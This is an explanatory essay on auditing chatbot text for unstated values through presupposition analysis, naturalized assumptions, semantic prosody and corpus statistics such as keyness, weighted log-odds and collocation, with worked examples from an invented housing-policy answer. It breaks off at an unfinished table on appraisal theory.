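# Discourse analysis as a way to find unstated values in AI-written text

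## Presuppositions, naturalized assumptions and evaluative collocations

Discourse analysis is the study of how language is used in whole texts and conversations, and of how meaning depends on what writers and readers take for granted. Linguists developed its methods on human language such as newspapers, policy papers and interviews. Researchers now also apply them to text from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because such text can carry values (views about what is good, fair or normal) without stating them. Someone who checks each claim in a chatbot's answer may find no error and still come away with a view that the answer contains no argument for.

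An invented example contains three kinds of unstated value. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a city could make housing more affordable, and receives this answer:

> After the failure of rent control, the city needs a plan that attracts private developers. Persistent calls for a rent freeze have slowed that work. With enough new building, many tenants could buy a home within five years.

The phrase "the failure of rent control" contains a presupposition, which is content that a sentence treats as already accepted. The user never mentioned a failure, and the answer gives no evidence of one. "Persistent calls" is an evaluative collocation, a habitual pairing of words that conveys approval or disapproval. English writers often put "persistent" before coughs, rumours and other nuisances, so the phrase makes the campaign for a rent freeze sound somewhat like a nuisance too. The last sentence rests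 on a naturalized assumption, a contestable view that a body of text treats as common sense. The user asked about affordable housing and the answer ends with tenants buying homes, which works as a conclusion only for a reader who already sees ownership as the goal. No single word expresses that view. The answer doesn't mention public housing or secure long-term renting.

### Presupposition and common ground

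The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes presupposing as taking something for granted, or acting as if one did, as background that everyone in a conversation shares. He first models this background, the common ground, as common belief, meaning that everyone believes the proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. This model is too strict because people often go along with things they do not believe, for instance to follow an argument or to plan for an emergency. Stalnaker therefore replaces belief with acceptance at the first level. A proposition is then common ground when everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

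This definition concerns speakers' attitudes, and whether a language model has such attitudes is an open question. Auditors can proceed without answering it. Stalnaker recommends describing the linguistic facts partly by what people can normally infer about the common ground when someone uses a given expression. A reader can draw that inference from a chatbot's answer as easily as from a newspaper column.

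Presupposition triggers are words and constructions that regularly signal a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten classes of them and describes these as a small sample. The table gives invented examples of the classes most likely to matter in prose about public affairs, and of "again" and "too".

| Trigger | Example | Presupposed content |
|---|---|---|
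| Definite description | The housing crisis will deepen. | There is a housing crisis. |
| Factive verb (know, realize, regret) | The mayor knows that landlords are leaving. | Landlords are leaving. |
| Aspectual verb (stop, continue) | The city has stopped protecting tenants. | The city used to protect tenants. |
| Temporal clause | Rents rose before the council gave in. | The council gave in. |
| Manner adverb | The council acted slowly on rents. | The council acted on rents. |
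| Cleft sentence | It was regulation that drove builders away. | Something drove builders away. |
| Quantifier | Every abandoned project hurt the city. | There were abandoned projects. |
| Iterative word | Rents are out of control again. | Rents were out of control before. |
| Additive particle | Small landlords suffered, too. | Someone else suffered. |

The encyclopedia's list also includes names, words with built-in restrictions such as "bachelor" (an adult man), and intonation, which plain text mostly cannot show.

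A trigger only nominates a candidate. The standard test is projection, the survival of a presupposition when the analyst embeds the sentence under negation, a question, a conditional or a modal such as "may". Take the sentence "The failure of rent control surprised the council":

- The failure of rent control did not surprise the council.
- Did the failure of rent control surprise the council?
- If the failure of rent control surprised the council, a new plan will follow.
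- The failure of rent control may have surprised the council.

All four versions still take for granted that rent control failed, but none commits the writer to the council's surprise. The original sentence therefore presupposes the failure and asserts the surprise.

Negation alone can mislead as a test for presuppositions, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends embedding a sentence in several constructions. It notes that "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. This matters for audits of values because they look for evaluative words like "tasty".

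Triggers can also occur without creating a presupposition. In 2008 General Dan McNeill told Reuters, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive." The verb "know" is factive, but the sentence presupposes nothing about whether Omar was alive. A conditional can also cancel a presupposition. "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" contains the definite description "the knave" but leaves open whether a knave exists. A program that only counts trigger words will count both sentences.

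Even when a trigger produces a presupposition, exactly what is presupposed can be uncertain. Someone who says "If Theo is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wet suit" seems to assume only that divers own wet suits. Someone who says "If Theo is in a generous mood, he'll bring his wet suit" seems to assume that Theo owns one. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers rely on plausibility to decide what is assumed. Two people coding the same passage may therefore agree that it presupposes something but disagree about what.

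Presuppositions differ from two other kinds of inference, entailment and conversational implicature. An entailment is whatever must be true if the sentence is true. A conversational implicature is something a listener infers because a cooperative speaker would otherwise have chosen different words. For example, "The city stopped most of the evictions" entails that the city stopped some evictions, presupposes that there were evictions to stop, and implicates that the city did not stop them all. When the sentence is negated, only the presupposition reliably remains. The writer can withdraw the implicature of the original sentence without contradiction ("in fact, it stopped them all"). The writer cannot sensibly deny its presupposition, but can do so after negating the sentence, as in "The city did not stop most of the evictions, because there were none."

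All three can carry values. The projection test identifies only presuppositions, so an audit that relies on it will miss an insult conveyed by implicature, as in "poor but honest".

### Accommodation

Speakers often pass on new information by presupposing things their listeners have not yet accepted. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) compared conversation to baseball. Both have a running score, and in conversation the score includes the propositions that the parties presuppose. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the walk does not turn three balls into four. In conversation, however, when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis called this adjustment accommodation.

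Hearers may accept a presupposition that is new to them because the speaker is in a position to know whether it is true. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he accepts it because Alice would know, and the conversation moves on. *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021), a chapter in a semantics handbook, has a similar case. Someone at a big-city university where many staff do without cars apologizes by saying "my car wouldn't start this morning". The phrase "my car" presupposes that the speaker has a car, even though nothing in the setting makes that shared knowledge.

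Bob's reasoning depends on Alice's authority on facts about her own family. A chatbot has no comparable authority on whether rent control failed, but a user who treats it as an expert may trust it just as much.

Accommodation has limits that bear on contested values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it works only when the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. In an example Stalnaker borrows from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter mentions to her father that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week". The father did not know she had a fiancé, and he will probably want to discuss it.

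On this account, a contestable presupposition should jar on readers and so give them some protection, but how much depends on what they already know and believe. "The failure of rent control" will jar on a tenant organizer but may pass unnoticed by someone who has never thought about the subject or who already agrees. Lewis's proviso that nobody objects is also easily met when nobody can object, as when a model drafts a speech or an article whose eventual audience never sees the chat. Even in conversation, objecting is disruptive. One of Lewis's examples, "Even George Lakoff could win", requires the presupposition that Lakoff is not a leading candidate, and a listener who thinks otherwise has to halt the discussion to say so. How often readers accept such content is an empirical question, and some social psychologists have concluded that people accept presuppositions automatically, even false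 ones.

### Naturalized assumptions

The projection test works on one sentence at a time, but finding naturalized assumptions requires reading across sentences. The concept comes from critical discourse analysis, which studies how language sustains relations of power. In *Critical Discourse Analysis*, Norman Fairclough (1995) uses "naturalize" for the process by which a dominant ideology comes to be accepted as non-ideological common sense. He locates ideology primarily in the "unsaid", which includes the implicit propositions that readers need, generally without being aware of them, to connect one sentence with the next. He uses a police interview, in which two male officers question a woman who has come to report a rape, to argue that a conversation can seem coherent because the participants treat ideological beliefs as ordinary background knowledge.

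Fairclough later sorted assumptions into three types. Edward Haig, in *Notes for Norman Fairclough’s Analysing Discourse*, sets them out for students, and they apply readily to the housing example:

- Existential assumptions concern what exists. "The housing shortage" assumes that there is one. Definite articles and words such as "this" and "those" often signal them.
- Propositional assumptions concern what is, can be or will be the case. "The council realized that builders need incentives" assumes that builders need incentives, and the factive verb signals it.
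- Value assumptions concern what is good or desirable. "Lower taxes can help attract developers" assumes that attracting developers is desirable. The signal here is "help".

Existential and propositional assumptions overlap heavily with the presuppositions that linguists test by projection. That test often misses value assumptions because they need no trigger. In Haig's example, readers take the phrase "a sense of unease, inequality and polarisation" to describe something bad because they recognize the value system behind the text, whether or not they share it. Haig also describes bridging assumptions, which supply a missing link between sentences. In a European Union policy paper, a sentence about economic progress follows one about globalization, and the passage is coherent only if the reader equates the two. The housing answer needs the same kind of bridging assumption between affordability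 and ownership.

The choice between asserting a view and assuming it is a matter of degree. Haig's notes include a scale that runs from wordings most open to other views to wordings least open to them. Applied to rent control, it gives:

1. Landlords' groups said that rent control had failed.
2. Rent control may have failed.
3. Rent control failed.
4. After the failure of rent control, the city needs a new plan.

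A fact-checker would ask for evidence for the third sentence. The same claim is easier to miss in the fourth, because the main clause is about the new plan.

Critics of this tradition object that anyone who exposes an ideology is claiming privileged access to the truth. Fairclough replies that to call a piece of discourse ideological is first of all to claim that it helps reproduce relations of power, whether or not it is false. This answers the objection, but nobody can establish an effect on power relations from the text alone. An audit of model output can make the more modest claim that a text presents a disputed view as settled, though this still depends on the analyst recognizing which views are disputed. Haig observes that critical discourse analysts usually study texts whose values they strongly disagree with. Analysts who work that way will be slower to notice assumptions they share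 than ones they don't.

### Semantic prosody

In evaluative collocations, a word takes on shading from the positive or negative words that habitually occur near it. The linguist Bill Louw called this shading a "semantic aura", as Oxford University Press (2023) recounts on its blog. The usual term is semantic prosody, which goes back to John Sinclair. Sinclair noticed that "happen" and "set in" tend to go with unpleasant events, as in "accidents happen" and "rot sets in". Michael Stubbs showed that people use "cause" far more often of problems, damage and concern than of anything welcome.

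Semantic prosody is less obvious than ordinary connotation, and dictionaries tend to leave it out. Linguists find it with a concordance, which lists every occurrence of a word with the text on either side. Corpus audits add statistics on which words occur together and on keyness, which is how much more or less often a word occurs in one body of text than in another.

Linguists disagree about what has the prosody. Many treat it as an attitude attached to a word, while Sinclair meant the function of a longer unit, the word together with its typical surroundings. Susan Hunston of the University of Birmingham addressed the disagreement in "Semantic Prosody Revisited", where "persistent" is one of the examples, and objected to assigning a word a fixed attitude regardless of context. For example, a persistent cough is unwelcome, but a persistent campaigner may be admirable, and an engineer who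 writes about persistent storage means only that the data survive when the power goes off. "Cause" likewise loses most of its negative association in a physics paper.

Hunston also cautions against using a corpus pattern to explain or predict how someone will react to a particular text. Concordance lines record many past uses, and a given reader may not respond to the next use in the usual way. An audit therefore can't rely on a simple list of words with a score for each. In the housing example, the analyst would want to see how the model describes campaigns on the other side. If it also writes of "persistent calls" for deregulation, the phrase may just be how it usually describes campaigns.

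### When an unstated value counts as a finding

Presuppositions are a normal part of any prose. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on presupposition opens by listing some of its own, including that readers understand English and that the article has more than one author. A sentence about the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago presupposes that the country has one, which nobody disputes. Writers could not do without such shortcuts, so a high count of presuppositions is not by itself evidence of bias.

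A presupposition is a candidate finding only if its content is contestable, meaning that informed people in the intended audience would dispute it. When a text presents contestable content as shared, corpus researchers call it a "potentially manipulative presupposition". The word "potentially" leaves open whether anyone meant to manipulate and whether any reader was misled. Contestability varies with the audience, so an auditor has to name the audience before coding begins. For example, the assumption that health care should be free at the point of use is close to common ground in Britain but disputed in the United States.

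The content also has to recur across outputs. The wording of a single answer may be due to chance, since chatbots usually word their answers differently from one run to the next, or to the user's question. If someone asks why rent control failed, the question already presupposes that it did, and an answer that repeats this reveals little about the model except that it will accept a user's premise. An auditor therefore needs many answers to neutrally worded prompts, and something to compare them with. If 60 of 200 answers refer to the failure of rent control and 2 refer to its success, the model leans towards treating it as a failure. If 30 refer to its failure and 30 to its success, each of those 60 answers contains a contestable presupposition, but the model doesn't lean consistently either way.

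The range of texts in which a naturalized assumption appears matters as well as its frequency. In the book that Haig annotates, Fairclough measures how far a view has become universal by how widely it serves as a background assumption in different sorts of text. If a model treats home ownership as the goal of housing policy only in answers about mortgages, the topic may explain it. The evidence that the assumption is naturalized is stronger if it also appears in the model's lesson plans, news summaries and letters to tenants.

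### Model judges and the three yardsticks

The main alternative to these linguistic methods is the LLM-as-judge audit, in which a researcher prompts a large language model (LLM) to label or score the outputs under study. The prompt usually contains a definition or a scoring scale, and the researcher analyses the labels much as they would those from human coders.

The criteria for comparing the methods are reliability, resources and coverage. Reliability is the extent to which independent coders agree on the labels for the same passages, or to which one coder, human or model, repeats its own labels on a second pass. Resources are the money and working time a method takes, including the time to train coders and check their work. Coverage is the share of a text's value-carrying assumptions that a method finds, and the kinds it can find at all.

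The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of passages on which two coders agree. It flatters them when the thing they are looking for is rare. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

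Suppose two coders read 100 passages and mark whether each contains a contestable presupposition.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 passages, so pₒ is 0.90. Each coder says "yes" 7 percent of the time. By chance they would both say "yes" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, and both say "no" with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so pₑ is 0.8698. Kappa is then 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23. Nearly all of the agreement comes from passages where both coders said "no". A coder who marked every passage "no" without reading it would agree with Coder A on 93 passages, more than Coder B did, but would have a kappa of 0.

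When a category is rare, a few passages can change kappa a lot. If Coder A changed one "no" to a "yes" that matched Coder B, kappa would rise from 0.23 to about 0.35. With 45 joint "yes", 45 joint "no" and the same 10 disagreements, kappa would be 0.80. A kappa from a small sample is hard to interpret without the counts.

Precision and recall are two further measures, used when one set of labels serves as the reference. Precision is the share of a method's flagged passages that are also flagged in the reference. Recall is the share of the passages flagged in the reference that the method also flags. With Coder A as the reference, Coder B's precision and recall are both 29 percent, because each coder flagged 7 passages and 2 were the same.

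Recall is the nearest available measure of coverage, but it counts only the assumptions listed in the reference. If the people who compiled the reference all regard home ownership as the natural goal of housing policy, they will not list that assumption, and missing it will not lower a method's recall. Their kappa would also stay high, because they share the same blind spot. Precision affects how much an analyst has to read. When 2 in 7 flags are correct, the analyst has to read three or four flagged passages to confirm each genuine one.

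## How a corpus audit of model text is carried out

A corpus is a body of text assembled for analysis. In a corpus audit, the auditor prompts a model many times, compares the vocabulary of the answers with that of other text, and uses the differences to decide which passages to read and code. Linguists call this combination of counting and interpretation corpus-assisted discourse analysis. Rayson and Potts (2019), in *Analysing keyword lists*, treat a list of keywords as a starting point for the linguist to interpret. The worked examples below use invented figures, and most continue the housing example.

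### Choosing prompts and sampling outputs

To find out how a chatbot writes about housing policy, an auditor needs prompts that represent what people ask about it. Logs of real conversations are the most realistic source, but some of the users' questions will be loaded. An auditor who writes the prompts can keep the wording neutral, but may ask questions that real users don't. One compromise is to collect real questions, rewrite the loaded ones, and keep the originals as a separate set. The prompts should also call for several kinds of writing, such as explanations, news summaries and letters, to test how widely an assumption recurs.

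A model's answers depend on more than the wording of the prompt. Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is. Companies also update their models, sometimes without changing the product's name. In *Generative AI in corpus linguistics*, a review of research up to July 2025, Lee lists variation between runs and model updates among the obstacles to replication.

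The auditor records the system prompt, the settings and the exact model version, and collects all the texts for a comparison within the same few days. The auditor enters each prompt in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Results from an API with no system prompt may not hold for a consumer app that runs on the same model.

The auditor also has to decide how many answers to draw from each prompt. Two hundred answers of 500 words make a corpus of 100,000 words, whether they come from 200 prompts or from ten answers to each of 20 prompts. The corpus built from 20 prompts contains less information, because ten answers to a question about tax credits resemble each other. If the auditor only wants to know how the model answers that one question, they are ten independent observations. If the conclusion is to cover housing policy in general, the sampling unit is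 the prompt, and each further answer to the same prompt adds less. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect, the denominator in this formula:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the share of the variation between answers due to differences between prompts. With 20 prompts, ten answers each and a ρ of 0.3, the 200 answers give about as much information as 54 independent ones. More answers to the same 20 prompts could never raise that number above about 67. Adding prompts is a better use of effort than adding answers per prompt, though two or three answers to each are useful for measuring how much the model varies by chance.

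### Choosing a reference corpus

Keyness always describes a difference between two corpora, so the choice of reference corpus determines what a result means.

Human text is the natural choice for comparison when the question is whether a model writes differently from people. Lee considers it appropriate to study AI-generated language as a variety of its own, and notes that many researchers now compile such text to compare it with human writing. The human texts have to match the model's answers in genre, topic, date and country. A chatbot's answers about housing would probably use words such as "consider" and "options" more often than newspaper articles do, simply because chatbots give advice. Human text also reflects values, so the same model could look slanted one way when compared with the property pages of a business newspaper and the opposite way when compared with a tenants' union newsletter.

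Text from another model is easier to match, since both models can answer the same prompts. This comparison suits a buyer choosing between two products, but it cannot reveal an assumption that appears equally often in both models' text.

The third option is text the same model writes when one group or viewpoint in the prompt is changed. The auditor might ask for a letter to a landlords' association and the same letter to a tenants' association, or request arguments for and against a rent freeze. Researchers who study human discourse have to use whatever comparable texts exist, because they cannot get a newspaper to rewrite its past coverage with one group swapped for another.

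In a study that Rayson and Potts describe, Clive Seale and colleagues compared the words used by men with prostate cancer and women with breast cancer in interviews and online support groups. The men's keywords included "catheter", "biopsy" and "incontinence", and the women's included "scared", "supportive" and "husband". The team read this as a difference between men and women, but the two groups also had different diseases. An auditor could avoid this problem by asking a model to write as a man and as a woman with the same disease.

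When an auditor compares texts from matched prompts, the swapped word will top the list of differences, so the auditor removes it. Some of the remaining differences will be appropriate, since a letter to landlords has more reason to mention mortgages than one to tenants. The comparison will not show assumptions that both versions share, for example if both letters treat home ownership as the goal of housing policy. Rayson and Potts cite a partial remedy from the linguist Paul Baker, which is to compare two corpora with each other and also with a larger third corpus.

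### Keyness

Before counting, the auditor defines what a word is. A program that treats "rent-control" as one word and "rent control" as two will count them separately, and one that ignores capital letters will merge "Polish" with "polish". Model text needs extra cleaning, so the auditor also removes formatting symbols and any sentence that only repeats the auditor's question, because the model didn't choose those words.

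The program then makes a frequency list for each corpus and compares the lists word by word. Suppose a word occurs a times in a model corpus of c words and b times in a reference corpus of d words. If the word were equally common in both, the expected counts would be:

E₁ = c(a + b) / (c + d)

E₂ = d(a + b) / (c + d)

Log-likelihood measures how far the actual counts depart from these:

LL = 2 × [a ln(a/E₁) + b ln(b/E₂)]

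Suppose "incentives" occurs 120 times in 100,000 words of model text and 30 times in 100,000 words of reference text. Both expected counts are 75, so the log-likelihood (LL) is 2 × [120 ln(120/75) + 30 ln(30/75)], or about 57.8. *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics* (Anthony, 2023) also gives a version with two more terms, for all the other words in each corpus, but they make almost no difference here. The conventional thresholds are 3.84 for a 5 percent significance level, 6.63 for 1 percent and 15.13 for 0.01 percent.

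Log-likelihood measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which grows with the size of the corpora. Rayson and Potts illustrate this with made-up words. In two corpora of 10,000 words each, counts of 100 and 50 give a log-likelihood of 17. With ten times as much text and counts of 1,000 and 500, the log-likelihood is 170, although the word is still twice as common in one corpus. Counts of 1,000 and 824 in the larger corpora also give 17. Since an auditor can generate almost unlimited text, they can make nearly any difference statistically significant.

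Log ratio, which the linguist Andrew Hardie proposed, measures the size of the difference:

log ratio = log₂[(a/c) / (b/d)]

The Log Ratio for "incentives" is log₂(4), which is 2. *Log Ratio*, an introduction from CASS, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, explains that each extra point represents a doubling, so a word with a score of 3 is eight times as common in one corpus as in the other. When a word is missing from one corpus, the ratio is infinite or zero, and Hardie advises replacing the zero frequency with 0.5.

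Log-likelihood is biased towards frequent words, including grammatical ones such as "the", and log ratio is biased towards very rare words. *Measuring Keyness*, a conference abstract, notes that researchers often combine a measure of effect size with a significance filter. For example, an auditor might drop every word with a log-likelihood below 15.13 and sort the rest by log ratio.

The negative keywords and lockwords in the output are also useful for finding values. Negative keywords are unusually rare in the model's text and can point to what the model leaves out. In the housing corpus, they might include "public" and "cooperative". Lockwords, CASS's term for words with a log ratio near zero, are about equally common in both corpora. If "homeowner" is a frequent lockword when two models are compared, it may point to a shared assumption that neither model's keyword list would contain.

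A list of single words can also miss a theme when the model uses many different words for it. "Burden", "hurdle", "bottleneck" and "red tape", for example, may each be too rare to appear on the list. Some programs therefore assign words to categories of meaning and calculate keyness for each category. Jonathan Culpeper did this for the characters in *Romeo and Juliet*. Rayson and Potts report that only five of the 77 words and phrases in one table of his key categories were keywords on their own.

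### Weighted log-odds

In *Fightin' Words*, the political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tried to rank words by how strongly they distinguish two groups, without favouring very common or very rare words. They tested the usual measures on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican list. Using ratios put obscure words at the top instead. The odds of a Republican using "baby" or a variant were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for the uninformative "April" was higher, at 7.4.

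Deleting common words beforehand is a popular fix, but it would also delete "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Monroe and colleagues instead divide each word's difference by its standard error. For groups i and j, the difference is a log-odds ratio:

δ = ln[(yᵢ + α) / (nᵢ + α₀ − yᵢ − α)] − ln[(yⱼ + α) / (nⱼ + α₀ − yⱼ − α)]

Its variance is approximately:

σ² ≈ 1/(yᵢ + α) + 1/(yⱼ + α)

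The final score is z = δ/σ. Here y is the number of times a group uses the word, and n is the group's total number of words. The quantities α and α₀ describe an informative Dirichlet prior, which works as if the analyst had added α₀ words of ordinary background text to each group before counting. The word occurs α times in that added text, in proportion to its usual frequency. The added text makes the two groups look more alike, so a word needs stronger evidence from the real text to get a high score.

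With a prior of 100,000 words, α for "incentives" is 75, because the word occurs 75 times per 100,000 words in the two corpora combined. The difference in log-odds is ln(195/199,805) − ln(105/199,895) ≈ 0.62. The variance is 1/195 + 1/105 ≈ 0.0147, so the standard error is 0.121 and z is about 5.1. The table compares "incentives" with a rare word and a very common one, in corpora of 100,000 words each.

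| Word | Model text | Reference text | Log-likelihood | Log ratio | z without prior | z with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| incentives | 120 | 30 | 57.8 | 2.00 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| homebuyers | 8 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| the | 6,000 | 5,700 | 7.7 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Log ratio ranks "homebuyers" level with "incentives", although "homebuyers" occurs only ten times. Log-likelihood ranks "the" above "homebuyers", although the frequency of "the" differs by only 5 percent. The weighted score clearly separates "incentives" from both words. With the prior, "the" only just passes the conventional cut-off of 1.96.

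In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error revealed the main difference between the parties. Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, while Democrats talked about the woman and her right to choose. Adding the prior then removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them. Because the auditor chooses the size of the prior, they should report it and check whether other sizes change the list.

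### Testing across prompts

Log-likelihood and weighted log-odds both treat every word as an independent observation, which is wrong for any corpus that consists of whole texts. Bestgen (2017), in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences*, repeats an example from Michael Oakes and Malcolm Farrow. The chi-squared test, a close relative of log-likelihood, identified "thalidomide" as one of the most typical words of British English, even though all 55 occurrences were in a single text.

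Bestgen measured how often this problem leads to wrong conclusions. He compared a million words of British English with a million words of American English, each made up of 500 extracts, using a very strict significance threshold. He then checked whether each difference also appeared between two much larger corpora. Log-likelihood flagged 805 words, of which 151 failed the check. The Fisher-Pitman test, which compares a word's average frequency per text, flagged 104 words, of which one failed. Ignoring words that occurred in fewer than 5 percent of the texts reduced log-likelihood's failures to 23 of 288 flagged words.

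Bestgen studied human writing, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a model that answers the same prompt ten times. Suppose 100 of the 120 occurrences of "incentives" come from ten answers to one question about tax credits. The answers to the other 19 prompts would use the word less often than the reference text does, but the word's log-likelihood would still be 57.8.

The remedy is to calculate the word's frequency separately for each prompt, averaging over repeated answers, and to compare prompts. In the Fisher-Pitman test, a program randomly reassigns the prompts' averages to the two corpora many thousands of times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Matched prompts allow a simpler test. If a word is more common in the landlord version of 16 prompts and in the tenant version of 4, the auditor can calculate how often 20 tosses of a fair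 coin would give a split at least that uneven, which is about 1.2 percent of the time.

That calculation is valid for a word the auditor chose in advance. An auditor who tests 10,000 words at the 5 percent level should expect about 500 false alarms if the corpora do not differ. Statistical corrections for multiple tests exist, but the auditor can also check more directly by finding keywords in the answers to half of the prompts, then testing only those words on the answers to the other half or on newly generated text.

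Dispersion, or how evenly a word is spread across texts, is also worth reporting separately. In *Not just frequency*, Gries (2025) compared academic prose with the rest of a standard corpus of American English. The 50 words with the highest log-likelihood included "staining" and "bronchial", each found in only one file. Gries proposes scoring frequency, association with the corpus and dispersion separately. In a model audit, a prompt is the equivalent of a file, so it is useful to print a figure such as "found in answers to 14 of 20 prompts" beside every keyword.

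### Collocation

Collocation shows which words a model puts together. The analyst chooses a node, the word under study, and counts the words within a window on either side of it. *Analyzing Co-occurrence Data* (Gries and Durrant, 2020) gives four or five words as the usual window size.

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 words contains "regulation" 200 times and "burdensome" 50 times, and that "burdensome" falls within four words of "regulation" 12 times. The windows contain 200 × 8 = 1,600 word positions, or 1.6 percent of the corpus. If the 50 uses of "burdensome" were scattered at random, 0.8 of them would fall inside the windows. Mutual information (MI) compares the observed count with the expected one:

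MI = log₂(observed / expected) = log₂(12 / 0.8) ≈ 3.9

The pairing is therefore 15 times as common as chance would produce. Rychlý (2008), in *A Lexicographer-Friendly Association Score*, proposed logDice, which compares the number of co-occurrences with the frequencies of the two words and ignores the size of the corpus:

logDice = 14 + log₂[2 × co-occurrences / (node frequency + collocate frequency)]

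The logDice score for this pair is 14 + log₂(24/250), or about 10.6. The maximum is 14, for two words that only ever occur together. Rychlý notes that most values are below 10 and that one extra point means the pairing is twice as frequent.

Adding irrelevant text raises MI. If the auditor added 100,000 words about gardening that contained neither word, the expected count would halve and MI would rise to 4.9, while logDice would stay at 10.6. LogDice is therefore more suitable for comparing models whose corpora differ in length or subject.

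The measures also produce very different lists. *Association measures*, a guide from the corpus website English-Corpora.org, shows the top collocates of "telescope" in 38 billion words of web text. MI gave oddities such as "siderostat-type" and "five-hundred-meter". The t-score, which measures the evidence for an association rather than its strength, gave "the", punctuation marks and "a". Log-likelihood also favoured grammatical words, though "hubble" and "space" came near the top. LogDice gave "hubble", "observatory" and "binoculars". The guide argues for the website's own method, which removes words with a low MI and ranks the rest by frequency. Gries and Durrant mention a common pair of minimums, an MI of 3 and five co-occurrences, but say that such thresholds are convenient in practice and have hardly any theoretical basis.

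Programs may use different formulas for measures with the same name. Rychlý's formula for MI leaves out the window and would give 6.9 for "burdensome regulation". Anthony's formula for logDice counts all 1,600 window positions instead of the 200 nodes and would give 7.9. An auditor who compares scores with those in a published study has to check the formula first.

MI and logDice are also symmetrical, so they can't show which word depends on the other. In this example, 24 percent of the uses of "burdensome" are near "regulation", but only 6 percent of the uses of "regulation" are near "burdensome". When the model calls something burdensome, it is quite often regulation, but these figures don't show that the model usually describes regulation as burdensome.

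### Reading concordances

A high score identifies a pairing to investigate, and the analyst then reads the passages that produced it. A concordance program lines up the occurrences of the node in a central column. These six lines are invented:

```
 critics argue that burdensome  regulation  keeps builders out of the city
the city should cut burdensome  regulation  before it raises any new money
  the plan replaces burdensome  regulation  with a single permit
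     tenants' groups deny that  regulation  is burdensome for large firms
 once the city ends burdensome  regulation  supply will recover
        builders found the new  regulation  less burdensome than the old
```

All six lines count equally towards the collocation score, but only the second, third and fifth assume that existing regulation is burdensome. The first attributes that view to critics, the fourth denies it, and the last reports builders' opinion of a change in the rules. If the same proportion held across the corpus, half of the score would come from passages that do not support the finding.

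Analysts usually sort the lines by the word to the left or right of the node, which brings repeated phrases together. When there are too many lines to read, they take a random sample rather than the first hundred, which may all come from the first few prompts. They group the lines by pattern, look for lines that do not fit, and open the full answer wherever a line is too short to make its meaning clear. The fifth line, for example, might come from an essay written for a user who asked for the case against regulation.

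The analyst also has to read the lines for words that the model uses in place of the expected ones. If the lines for "regulation" are mostly critical, the analyst also reads those for "protections", "standards" and "rules", because the model may use a favourable word for some laws and an unfavourable word for others.

### Searching for presupposition triggers

Keyness and collocation can lead an auditor to presuppositions, but the auditor can also search for their triggers directly. The simplest tool is a word list containing items such as "again", "realize", "continue" and "stop". It finds every form the auditor included, but it also returns false matches, such as the noun in "bus stop". Another is "the mayor stopped to talk to tenants", which, unlike "the mayor stopped talking to tenants", does not presuppose that the mayor had been talking to them before.

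Part-of-speech patterns are more selective. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, article and so on, and the auditor searches for sequences of labels. Searching for "stop" as a verb followed by a verb ending in "-ing" excludes the bus stops and the mayor's chat. The sequence "the", noun, "of", noun finds "the failure of rent control", but it also returns unwanted matches such as "the city of Vienna".

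A parser works out the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, which is needed to identify some triggers. For example, "It was regulation that drove builders away" is a cleft sentence, but "It was clear that builders had left" is not, although both contain "it was ... that". A parser can usually distinguish the two. It can also distinguish "before the council gave in", which contains a clause, from "she spoke before the council". But it cannot determine that "the council stepped in before the tower collapsed" probably means that the tower did not collapse.

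Most of what a search returns will be harmless, however precise the search is. Definite descriptions are the largest class. A corpus of 100,000 words may contain 6,000 uses of "the", and the great majority introduce things such as the city, the council or the end of the year. If 2 percent carried contestable content, the auditor would read 6,000 hits to find 120. A more selective pattern returns fewer hits to read but misses other wordings, such as "rent control's failure". Someone still has to apply the projection test to each promising hit and judge whether its content is contestable for the intended audience. Researchers who count potentially manipulative presuppositions in model-written speeches have to make the same two judgements.

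A list, pattern or parser would miss an assumption that has no trigger, such as the housing answer's treatment of ownership as the goal. To estimate how much the searches miss, the auditor can have people read a random sample of complete answers without seeing the search results, then compare the readers' findings with those results.

### Coding attitude

Coding turns the selected passages into data that others can check. To code evaluative language, many discourse analysts use appraisal theory, which the linguists James Martin and Peter White set out in *The Language of Evaluation* (2005). The theory divides attitude into three main categories, each with subdivisions.

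| Category | What the writer evaluates | Example |
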